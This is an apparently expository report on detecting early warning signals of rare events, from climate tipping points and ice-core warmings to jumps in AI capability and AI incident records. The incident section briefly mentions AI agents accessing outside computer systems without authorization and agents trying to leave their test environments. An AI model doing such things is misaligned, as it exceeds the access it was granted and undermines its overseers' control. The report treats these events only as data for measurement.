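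As the system nears the tipping point, the valley flattens and α falls towards zero. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per year, the variance becomes five times as large, and the correlation between readings a year apart rises from 0.61 to 0.90.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen insist that variance and autocorrelation must both rise to count as a warning. The correlation time is 1/α, where α is the recovery rate, so the variance divided by the correlation time is σ²/2, which stays constant if the noise strength σ does. Stronger noise alone would raise the variance but leave the autocorrelation unchanged. Autocorrelation could rise alone only if the noise weakened exactly in step with the recovery rate. Requiring both signs also limits data snooping, because an analyst can no longer report whichever one happened to rise.

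Simulations of a landscape with two valleys produced two kinds of jump. In the first, one valley slowly flattened and was due to disappear after 900 time units. The system jumped shortly before then, and its variance and autocorrelation both rose before the jump, the variance more clearly. In the second, the landscape never changed, and stronger noise eventually pushed the system into the other valley. The theory predicts no warning in this case, but chance jumps can appear to have one if researchers select records because they end in a jump.

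### Which sudden changes the theory covers

The theory mainly covers one kind of tipping point, the saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state and a neighbouring unstable state merge and disappear. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews experiments in which the expected warning signs appeared. Populations of yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly from disturbances as researchers brought them close to collapse. In another experiment, researchers introduced a predator into one lake and used a neighbouring lake as a control.

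But other sudden changes aren't preceded by slowing down. In one model of a food chain spread over six patches of habitat, a small increase in environmental randomness wipes out the top predator, and neither the variance nor the skew of any population changes beforehand. In another model, a prey population's variance falls as predation approaches the level that will destroy it. Slowing down can also occur before smooth changes, so the same sign can precede a collapse in one system and a gradual change in another.

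Even a system with the right kind of tipping point may give no warning. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) list three ways this can happen: an outside shock can push the system into a different state, ordinary noise can do the same, or conditions can change too fast for a gradual trend to show. They also point out that analysts choose the length of the moving window, and that filling in readings to make them evenly spaced adds artificial autocorrelation. Even an indicator that comes from theory can therefore have many versions.

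The prior for critical slowing down depends on how common such tipping points are in the system being studied. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large meta-analysis of field data in which researchers could rarely detect a threshold response to a small change in conditions. Ecological records are often short and noisy, so thresholds may be more common than those detections suggest, but an analyst should not assume that a system has one just because a model of it does.

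In *From patterns to predictions*, a comment in *Nature*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) doubted that truly generic warning signals exist and recommended studying each system in detail. In their example, a simulation of North Atlantic cod, basic knowledge of births and deaths doubled the accuracy of predicting an approaching collapse. Using what is known about a system's own mechanism is better than assuming that every system shares the same one.

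### The Greenland warmings

During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by as much as 16.5°C within decades, then cooled more slowly. Researchers study these warmings, called Dansgaard-Oeschger events, through oxygen isotopes in ice cores, which reflect the temperature. About 17 occurred between 60,000 and 11,700 years ago. That is far more events than most forecasters of rare disasters have, yet researchers still disagree about whether any warning signs preceded them.

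Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no warming that followed a significant rise in both variance and autocorrelation. They concluded that noise had caused the jumps and that predicting such jumps might be wishful thinking. The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because slower processes in the same record could have hidden a real signal.

A later study suggested that a fast process, operating over decades, caused the warmings and that its signs would appear only in fast fluctuations. Boers (2018), in *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record*, tested this idea on data with one reading every five years, after filtering out fluctuations slower than a century. To see how many warnings chance would produce, he picked 17 random dates and counted the warnings before them, repeating the whole procedure 10,000 times.

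| Sign before the warming | Warmings with the sign, out of 17 | 95% threshold from random dates |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 12 | 9 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 7 | 7 |
| Both | 6 | 5 |

The number of warmings with both signs was just above what chance would usually produce. The thresholds also show that false alarms would be common, since a rise in variance could precede up to nine of 17 random dates without this being unusual. Boers sees "little predictive power" in the signals but values them as clues to what caused the warmings.

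Boers's result has other weaknesses. The dust record from the same ice core, which is closely correlated with the isotope record, showed both warning signs before only one warming. He also counted warnings in 55 frequency bands and found the most in fluctuations lasting 10 to 50 years. The random-date test, as he describes it, doesn't repeat that choice of band. The most serious weakness is that researchers proposed the fast process after the broader search had failed, and Boers tested it on the same warmings. The hypothesis has not yet predicted anything about new events, although he considers it confirmed.

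*Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (Lohmann, 2025) tests the mechanism itself. Large volcanic eruptions briefly cool the climate, so Lohmann used eight measurements from one ice core to track how the climate recovered after 746 eruptions. He divided each cold or mild period into thirds and averaged the response in each third. Before the abrupt warmings, the response was the same in all three. Before the abrupt coolings that ended the mild periods, three of the eight measurements showed a stronger response in the last third, and that response seemed to last about two years longer.

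The usual statistical signs did not match this well. Variance rose before both warmings and coolings in nearly all the measurements. Before the coolings, dust showed slower recovery but no rise in variance, while several other measurements showed a rise in variance but no slower recovery. Lohmann concludes that the record does not confirm variance and autocorrelation as reliable warnings. His test isn't conclusive either, since some eruptions may have triggered warmings before the climate was unstable enough to slow down.

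In *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series*, Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue (2026) allowed for the long memory of climate records and let the variance change separately from the autocorrelation. They found no clear rise in autocorrelation before any of 17 warmings. Two earlier studies had found a rise before five warmings, but they assumed constant noise. When Sørbye and colleagues let the noise vary in one of those earlier methods, the five results disappeared.

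However, the new method often misses real increases. In simulations it detected 29% of them in series of 200 readings and 67% in series of 1,000, and nine of the 17 cold periods had fewer than 300 readings. The recent evidence only slightly favors the view that the Greenland warmings came without warning. The same two signs would probably not give a clearer answer to an economist with five crises to study.

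### Estimating a tipping date

Some researchers go further and estimate when a system will tip. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes the idea of estimating how the recovery rate has changed and extending the trend to zero. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen made a well-known estimate of this kind in 2023, which put a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards, around the middle of this century.

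An invented example shows how easily such dates change. Suppose the recovery rate was 0.50 per year fifty years ago and is 0.40 now. If it keeps falling in a straight line, it reaches zero 200 years from now. But near a saddle-node bifurcation, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. If conditions worsen steadily, the square of the rate therefore falls in a straight line. It has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16 and reaches zero about 89 years from now. If today's rate is off by up to 0.05, the result could be anywhere from 48 to 213 years. The calculation also assumes that conditions will keep worsening at the same speed and that noise will not tip the system early.

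In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in *Science Advances* that these uncertainties are too large to predict tipping times for major parts of the climate from historical data, even if a tipping point is approaching. They questioned the assumptions behind the extrapolation, the use of a single series to represent a whole ocean circulation, and the way researchers fill gaps in old observations. Sørbye and colleagues also mention short records, indirect measurements and biased climate models. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) adds that the studies assume a saddle-node bifurcation, although it isn't clear that the collapses in climate simulations are jumps between two stable states.

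Sørbye and colleagues found a 99.2% probability that autocorrelation rose in a reconstruction of Atlantic temperatures from 1235 to 1931. But most of that period came before large greenhouse gas emissions, and a rise in one reconstructed series is little evidence of when a future collapse would occur.

### Near misses

Lohmann gained observations by studying disturbances that the climate survived. Safety engineers do something similar with near misses. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accident precursor programme, analysts examine equipment failures and other incidents at nuclear plants. For each incident, they estimate the probability that it would have damaged the reactor core, given what had failed and which safety systems still worked. An incident counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million.

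Suppose a record contains no accidents but 100 precursors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming one. The expected number of accidents is 0.1, but an analyst can test an indicator such as a maintenance backlog against the 100 precursors. The gain may be much smaller if the precursors differ in severity. If one had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming an accident and the other 99 had a 1 in 100,000 chance each, the first would account for 91% of the total risk. Weighted by risk, the 100 precursors would provide about as much information as 1.2 equally serious ones.

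The method assumes that accidents start the same way as near misses and that the indicator detects both equally well. It fails when disasters start differently. In 2011 a tsunami disabled most of the backup power at the Fukushima plant at once, and a record of ordinary equipment failures would have given little warning of that. If an indicator detects 80% of near misses, but only half of all accidents start the same way and it detects 10% of the others by chance, it will detect 45% of accidents.

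Changes in reporting can also mislead. Staff often report more incidents after a serious accident elsewhere, so an indicator that rises at the same time will seem to predict near misses. As with the events themselves, the analyst has to define a near miss in advance, for example as a fall of 15% to 20% in the share index.

### Pooling similar systems

An analyst with two crises in one country can borrow information from others. She could pool all the countries and assume that the indicator has the same hit rate everywhere, or treat each country separately and learn almost nothing. Partial shrinkage is a compromise, in which each country's estimate moves towards the average, and moves further if the country has few events. A simple version is

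estimated hit rate = (hits + kμ)/(events + k),

where μ is the average hit rate across countries, and k is larger the more alike the countries are.

Suppose the average hit rate is 50% and true hit rates vary between countries with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, which makes k equal to 8. A country with two hits in two events then gets an estimate of (2 + 4)/(2 + 8) = 60% instead of its raw rate of 100%, and a country with no hits in two gets 40%. A country with 18 hits in 20 gets 79%, fairly close to its raw rate of 90%, because its own record gets more weight when it has more events.

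The method assumes that the analyst had no reason, before seeing the results, to expect this country to differ from the others in a particular direction. She also has to estimate k from the differences between countries, which is hard with only three or four countries. Gertsik and colleagues note that earthquake forecasters routinely make a stronger assumption, which they rarely state, that the same precursor readings imply the same probability everywhere.

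Lohmann pooled 22 cycles of warming and cooling on the explicit assumption that each went through the same stages, so that the middle third of a 300-year cold period matches the middle third of a 3,000-year one. If time since the last change matters instead, the pooled average mixes different stages and may hide a real signal.

Pooling also fails when a sign has opposite meanings in different systems. If variance rises before collapse in half the populations and falls in the other half, the average shows no change. A single event can also dominate the average. Boers suspects that this happened in an earlier study of the Greenland warmings, where the average over 17 events showed a significant rise in variance but only two of the events did individually. Leaving out one event at a time would reveal this. The shrinkage formula also treats crises that spread from country to country as independent.

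### From mild events to severe ones

Mild events are often common where severe ones are rare. Seismologists use the Gutenberg-Richter law, which relates the number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude M to the magnitude:

log₁₀ N = A − bM.

In most regions b is close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. A region with 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in 50 years should have about one of magnitude 7 or more in that time, and about one of magnitude 8 or more in 500 years.

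On its own, this gives only a base rate, but it can help test an indicator that changes how often earthquakes happen and not how large they become. If such an indicator tripled the rate of magnitude 5 earthquakes, it would also triple the rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes, so the analyst could test it on 100 events instead of one. Gertsik and colleagues give a physical reason why the two rates might rise roughly together. When a spreading rupture reaches a patch of stronger rock, tiny differences in strength can decide whether it stops there as a small earthquake or breaks through and becomes a large one.

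Extreme-value theory makes such extrapolation more general. Hydrologists apply it to floods, insurers to storm losses, and some AI researchers to rare model behaviour. For a wide range of distributions, the amount y by which an event exceeds a high threshold approximately follows

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s sets the typical size of the excess and ξ sets how slowly the probability falls for very large ones. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/s).

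Suppose an analyst has data on 50 market falls of more than 10%, with s equal to 5 percentage points, and wants the probability that such a fall will exceed 40%. The probability is about 1 in 400 if ξ = 0, 1 in 50 if ξ = 0.2, and 1 in 21 if ξ = 0.4. An estimate of ξ = 0.2 from 50 falls has a standard error of about 0.17, so she cannot rule out either of the other values. The probability depends more on ξ the further she extrapolates beyond the largest fall in the record.

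A larger sample of mild events reduces that error, but it doesn't help if severe events have a different cause, as in the landscape with two valleys. In Ditlevsen and Johnsen's second simulation, small fluctuations around the bottom of the valley have a standard deviation of 0.125, and the ridge is 1 unit, or eight standard deviations, away. An analyst who fits a normal distribution to these fluctuations would expect the system to reach the ridge about once in ten trillion time units. It actually crosses about once in 13,000, because the slope becomes gentler towards the ridge. The analyst would miss this because the small fluctuations hardly ever go far enough to show it.

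## Jumps in AI capability: finding breaks and indicators in a short record

A jump in AI capability exists only as a pattern in test scores, unlike an earthquake, which nobody doubts afterwards. An analyst therefore has to establish that there was a jump, or a lasting change of pace, before asking whether it had warning signs. She can snoop twice, when she looks for the event and when she looks for its warning signs. Scores that allow a fair comparison between models also go back only about five years and contain perhaps three events that anyone would call a jump.

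### The cost of searching for a date

Suppose the best score rises in a straight line, and an analyst suspects that the line became steeper at some point. If she named the date in advance, she can fit a line with a bend at that date, divide the change in slope by its standard error and square the result. In a long record with no real bend, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. If she instead tries every date and keeps the one that fits best, the statistic has more chances to exceed 3.84 by luck, so she needs a higher threshold.

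In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how much higher the significance threshold must be when researchers search the record for the date of a break. If one coefficient may have changed at any date in the middle 70% of the record, the threshold at the 5% level is about 8.7. (He first gave 8.85, then corrected his tables in 2003.) A statistic of 8.7 has a p-value of 0.3% at a date fixed in advance, so searching for the date raises the risk of a false positive about as much as testing 16 independent candidates. Andrews left out the ends of the record because a slope fitted to two or three points can take almost any value. Searching the middle 80% raises the threshold to about 9.

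These figures assume a long record, a coefficient that changes abruptly and an explanatory variable without a trend. A line of scores against time breaks the last assumption, because time itself is a trend. If the line may bend but not jump, neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit, so the search costs less. The crossing argument that physicists use for the look-elsewhere effect gives, for evenly spaced scores with independent errors and a search over the middle 80%,

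P(best statistic > c) ≤ P(χ² > c) + 1.21 e^(−c/2),

which is 5% at c = 6.8. An analyst who searched for the date but kept the bar of 3.84 would find a bend in about one straight trend in five. As with lead times, trying more closely spaced dates adds almost nothing to the cost.

### A bend in April 2024

The research group Epoch AI used this kind of search on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in trend, spaced hours apart, and fitted a line with a single bend at each one. The best-fitting line bent on 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, an 85% increase that Epoch rounds to 90%.

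Six of the 17 models came out before the bend and 11 after it. The first four appeared within 14 weeks, with scores from 104 to 119, so the estimate of the earlier pace depends mostly on how that cluster compares with two later models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Epoch urges caution about scores from before 2023, though it found that leaving them out did not change its conclusions much.

The statistic for the bend, calculated from the 17 published scores, is 10.0. The 5% threshold, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating noise from so few points, is 4.6 for a date fixed in advance and about 9.4 after searching for the date. Correcting for the search raises the p-value from 0.7% to about 4%, so the bend is still significant at the 5% level, but only narrowly. The calculation assumes that the scores are independent and equally noisy, but the five earliest models account for more than three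 quarters of the squared error around the bent line.

Epoch supported the bend with two standard measures, AIC and BIC, which reward a good fit and penalize each extra parameter. The bent line scored better on both. But with 17 points spaced like these, a bent line would score better on BIC for roughly one in six trends that are really straight, and on AIC for nearly one in three, because the penalty for the date parameter is too small to account fully for the search for the best date. Epoch also resampled the data 2,000 times and searched for the date again each time, as a fair procedure should. The 90% interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

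The best evidence for a change came later, with the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. For that date, the bent line predicts a record score of 162.9, while a single straight line through the same 17 points predicts 156.9. A later edition of Epoch AI's index gives the model a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. This score could not have influenced the choice of the 2024 break date, so it rules out the single straight line fairly convincingly. A smooth upward curve might have predicted the score as well as the bent line, but Epoch had not compared the two.

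The record also changes after publication. The first edition lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132.3 points in May 2024, making it a record-setter just after the bend. In the later edition, the May version of that model has 127.2 points, and a version from September has 132.7. Replacing this one record-setter with the next model in line, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moves the best date for the bend by only about a month, but an analyst trying to show that some sign came six weeks before the bend would have to redo the analysis.

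### A second series with the same models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. Epoch AI found a break in this series too, a 40% acceleration in October 2024, and called it consistent with the break in its own index.

The two series measure mostly the same models, so they are not independent evidence. Of the 33 models in the METR data that Epoch used, at least 26 also have a score on Epoch's index. Fifteen of the 33 set a record for time horizon, six of them before October 2024. Measuring the same models a second way can show that the speed-up isn't limited to one set of tests, but it can't show that the speed-up would happen again if history were rerun. The dates of the two breaks also agree less well than they seem to. Epoch's 90%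 interval for the break in its own index ends in August 2024, two months before the break in METR's series.

The size of the acceleration depends on the start date the analyst chooses. According to the online post *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon doubled about every seven months over the full record but every 3.5 months among models from 2024 onwards. The post warns that this could be an artefact of METR's choice to use only coding tasks.

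Individual points can also be very uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader. But the journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. A single point this uncertain at the end of the record can create an apparent jump.

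### A jump or a faster pace

A bent line can show only a change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight shapes: a straight line; separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models; a line that may have one break, if the break improves the BIC; and five curves that steepen in different ways, the most extreme of which reaches infinity on a finite date. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024.

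Epoch fitted each shape to the early part of the record, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It decided in advance to judge the shapes mainly by their errors over the next six months. Testing forecasts is stricter than comparing fits on the full record, since an overly flexible curve can fit the full record well but usually forecasts badly. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only numbered releases from three companies, to check that its conclusions did not depend on how the data were prepared.

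The separate lines did best on three of the four measures: Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which is based on unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch suggests that companies had not trained their models for the conditions of that test, which allows five attempts and no outside tools. It adds that about one year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models is too little to detect a break reliably.

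Dividing the models into these two groups makes sense, but a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn a line for a kind of model that did not exist yet. The result therefore describes what happened but does not show that anyone could have foreseen it. Several other steepening curves also fit the data well, and Epoch says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

The jump itself was modest, at 4.7 points. In its September 2026 edition, Epoch AI puts the trend line for non-reasoning models at 132.6 points on the day the first reasoning models came out, and the line for reasoning models at 137.3. At the earlier pace of about 6 points a year, that gap equals roughly nine months of progress. The increase in pace to 14 points a year has mattered much more since then.

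### Anthropic's models since October 2025

In late 2026 METR examined whether another acceleration had begun, this time inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured by Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR's overall judgement is less precise than this interval. METR puts the current pace at around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

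How far the interval can be trusted depends on how October 2025 was chosen as the dividing date. If METR compared the past year with the time before it, there was little search to correct for. If someone picked the month in which the plotted scores turn upwards, the interval is too narrow unless the calculation repeated that search, as Epoch's did. The podcast host Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the line as suddenly becoming about twice as steep around that month, which is the kind of change a search would look for. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that the estimate varies more with the report's choices of method than the interval suggests.

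Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose from 126.5 points in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. It then reached 162.5 on 9 June 2026, rising at 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier rate. Anthropic released nothing with a higher score in the next nine weeks, so extending the second period to mid-August, when the table ends, lowers the ratio to 1.4. The public scores therefore also suggest an acceleration, but its estimated size depends heavily on the end date the analyst chooses.

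According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. Thezvi adds that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos, a new line of larger Claude models, with no change of pace before or after. That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included.

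But there are only three of these models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training ended between July and October. If the record dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of their training, the last part of the line will look too steep. A two-month difference would make two years of progress in 14 months look like two years of progress in 12, raising the speedup factor from about 1.7 to 2.

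According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it is very uncertain about that figure. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

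Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a separate analysis by the company within weeks.

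Some critics doubt that the benchmarks measure the right thing. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. His figures include little or no data from Anthropic, so they don't directly contradict METR's estimate, but they make it less likely that a doubling on well-specified tasks means a doubling of useful research.

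A similar dispute arose over Mythos earlier in 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's index, and suggests that Anthropic's version of the index probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for those internal tests, and that a one-off increase in model size would cause only a temporary jump. METR's later data are evidence against a temporary jump, but not against the concern about internal tests.

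Even the definition of the event has changed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR also says that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the doubling threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not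 meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

Both statements can be true. But an analyst who dates the event from the filing is treating a forecast as an event, while one who dates it from the scores gets October 2025. Any indicator with a lead time of up to a year could look good with one date and useless with the other.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The best-known attempt to explain jumps concerns individual abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On tasks such as three-digit addition, models scored close to zero or chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

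Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols, a model gets each right with probability q, and only a perfect answer counts. The chance of a perfect answer is q¹⁰, which goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35% as q rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model improved steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to scores that give partial credit, or used enough test questions to measure very low success rates, much of the sudden improvement became gradual.

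An analyst can use the probability of each correct symbol as an early indicator, because it rises before the event and comes from a mechanism rather than a search. Even so, not every jump is an illusion. A sum or program that is 90% correct is useless to people who need it to be fully correct, so a sudden rise in perfect answers can still be a sudden change in what a model is useful for. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also reported that on some tasks, models stayed at chance level until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain point, even with scores that give partial credit.

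Results on multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast. In another paper from 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found that they depend on the probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers as well as to the right one. A model can give the right answer more probability than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen even more.

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to forecast emergence by experiment. They gave smaller models extra training on a task and found that the sudden improvement then appeared at a lower level of general capability, which fell further as they used more examples. They measured this shift and extrapolated from it to estimate how capable a model must be to manage the task without extra training. They tested the method on four standard benchmarks where larger models were already known to succeed, and in some cases correctly predicted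 the results of models trained with up to four times as much compute. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, as it did in the early 2020s, the method gives at most a year's warning. The test was also small and retrospective.

Some forecasts of AI capability have been made in advance, with mixed results. OpenAI reported in 2023 that, before GPT-4 finished training, it had used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, and the prediction was close. On another task in the same report, models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A 2025 review by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of the cases they examined.

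These forecasts also assume that the next model is a larger version of the last. The largest documented change of pace in recent years coincided with a new way of training models, so measurements on smaller models of the old kind would probably have given no warning of it. However, a method that forecasts performance on single tasks can be tested on hundreds of tasks, while an indicator of changes in the overall frontier can be tested on perhaps three events.

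### Discontinuities in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for more events in the history of technology. It examined nearly forty trends, from the size of ships to the power of explosives, and measured each sudden advance by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress. By 2020 the group had found ten advances that would each have taken more than a century, including nuclear weapons and the ceramic superconductors of the 1980s.

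The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was worth about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, far below the ten years that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. It could still be important, because a very fast trend can change the world without departing from its past rate.

An analyst could in principle test an indicator on the ten large discontinuities, but the group gathered many of its cases by asking for examples of sudden progress. She would need a comparison set of technologies that advanced smoothly, and she would have to assume that whatever preceded a jump in ship size could precede one in AI.

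### Fifty benchmarks and three jumps

Suppose an analyst has four years of monthly scores on 50 benchmarks and a list of three jumps in overall capability. She tests whether an unusually fast rise on any benchmark warns of a jump three, six, nine or twelve months later. This gives her 200 candidate indicators. Suppose also that each candidate's warnings cover a tenth of the record.

If a worthless candidate has a 10% chance of catching each jump, it catches all three with probability 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Among 200 independent worthless candidates, the chance that at least one catches all three is 18%, and on average between five and six catch two or more. Even a perfect record on three jumps therefore fails the usual 5% test. With a fourth jump, the chance that at least one candidate has a perfect record by luck falls to 2%, so a perfect record would pass.

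Even 18% understates the chance of a false find in most real searches. If there are five plausible jumps and she can decide afterwards which three were genuine, the chance that at least one candidate catches three rises to 82%. If all three jumps and all the benchmarks' alarms fall in the second half of the record, perhaps because the benchmarks did not exist earlier, each candidate is in alarm for a fifth of the months in that half. The chance that at least one catches all three jumps is then 80%. Overlap between benchmarks lowers these figures somewhat, since companies train their models for many of the same tests.

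The index that defines the jumps may also contain the benchmarks that are supposed to predict them. Todd describes Epoch's index as a combination of 37 benchmarks. If a new model does very well on five of them, the index rises, and those five will seem to have predicted the jump if their results came out first. When testing a benchmark as an indicator, the analyst should leave it out of the index. The analyst should also use scores as first published, because Epoch recalculates the index as new results arrive.

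### A rule that someone could register now

METR's report can serve as a warning sign. If unreleased models are improving faster than before, progress at the public frontier should speed up when companies release them or their successors. The rule below tests this using calendar years, which avoids the need to search for a break.

- *Event.* Between 1 January and 31 December, the record on Epoch's index rises at least 1.5 times as much as in the previous calendar year. A model counts in the year of its public release, with the first score that Epoch publishes for it, provided that score appears by the end of the following February.
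- *Alarm.* A year is an alarm year if, by 30 November of the year before, an independent evaluator with access to unreleased models has reported that a leading company is progressing at 1.5 times its earlier rate or more. METR's report makes 2027 an alarm year.
- *Reference forecast.* The chance of an event is 25% in any year.
- *Claim.* The chance of an event is 75% in an alarm year. The rule makes no claim about other years.
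- *Score.* The evidence starts at 1. An event in an alarm year multiplies it by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and an alarm year without an event multiplies it by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.
- *Stopping.* The rule passes at 20 and fails at 1/20. If Epoch discontinues the index, the test ends with the evidence as it stands.

On Epoch's scores, 2024 would have counted as an event, but 2023 and 2025 would not have, so 25% is a reasonable guess at the base rate, but only a guess. Because each year is compared with the one before, a lasting change of pace counts only once. If a company keeps its best model private, the year may end without an event even though the company's research sped up. That still counts as a miss, because the rule forecasts public models.

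Three successes in a row would raise the evidence to 27 and pass the test, which could happen at the end of 2029 at the earliest. The 2027 result alone will change the odds by only a factor of three, up or down.

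## AI incidents: indicators from a sparse and changing record

Databases of AI incidents hold thousands of entries, but these range from fake celebrity adverts to errors in court filings, and they include few serious events of any one kind. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser) from several developers accessed outside computer systems without authorization. Commentators soon pointed to what they saw as earlier warning signs. To judge those signs, an analyst has to know how many separate events there were, and that count varies widely between the available records.

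### What each record counts

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) create one record for each event and attach news reports to it. They add any later lawsuit or investigation to the same record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. By September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1697 and report numbers 7977, or nearly five reports per incident, according to the AIID's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*.

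The editors' guide excludes most failures that stay inside a test and most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed, so an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment will usually be missing. That is sensible for an archive of harm, but an analyst needs those failed attempts as comparison cases.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It uses language models to sort news stories into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor held about 18,935 entries in November 2026, eleven times the AIID's total. One entry is a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

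Developers' voluntary disclosures cover what a company found and decided to publish. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a California law has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. Both laws set a high threshold, so these mandatory reports cover far fewer events than the news does.

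Pooling the sources adds records without making the total more informative. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* describes a new register with 25,824 records from seven collections, including the AIID and the OECD monitor, and warns that several records may describe the same event. Another register, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, separates harm that happened from harm that a researcher showed to be possible. Enkrypt AI sells AI security products, but the distinction is useful because a demonstration is not an event that an indicator could have predicted.

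### Why reports rise

The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

reports = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents reported.

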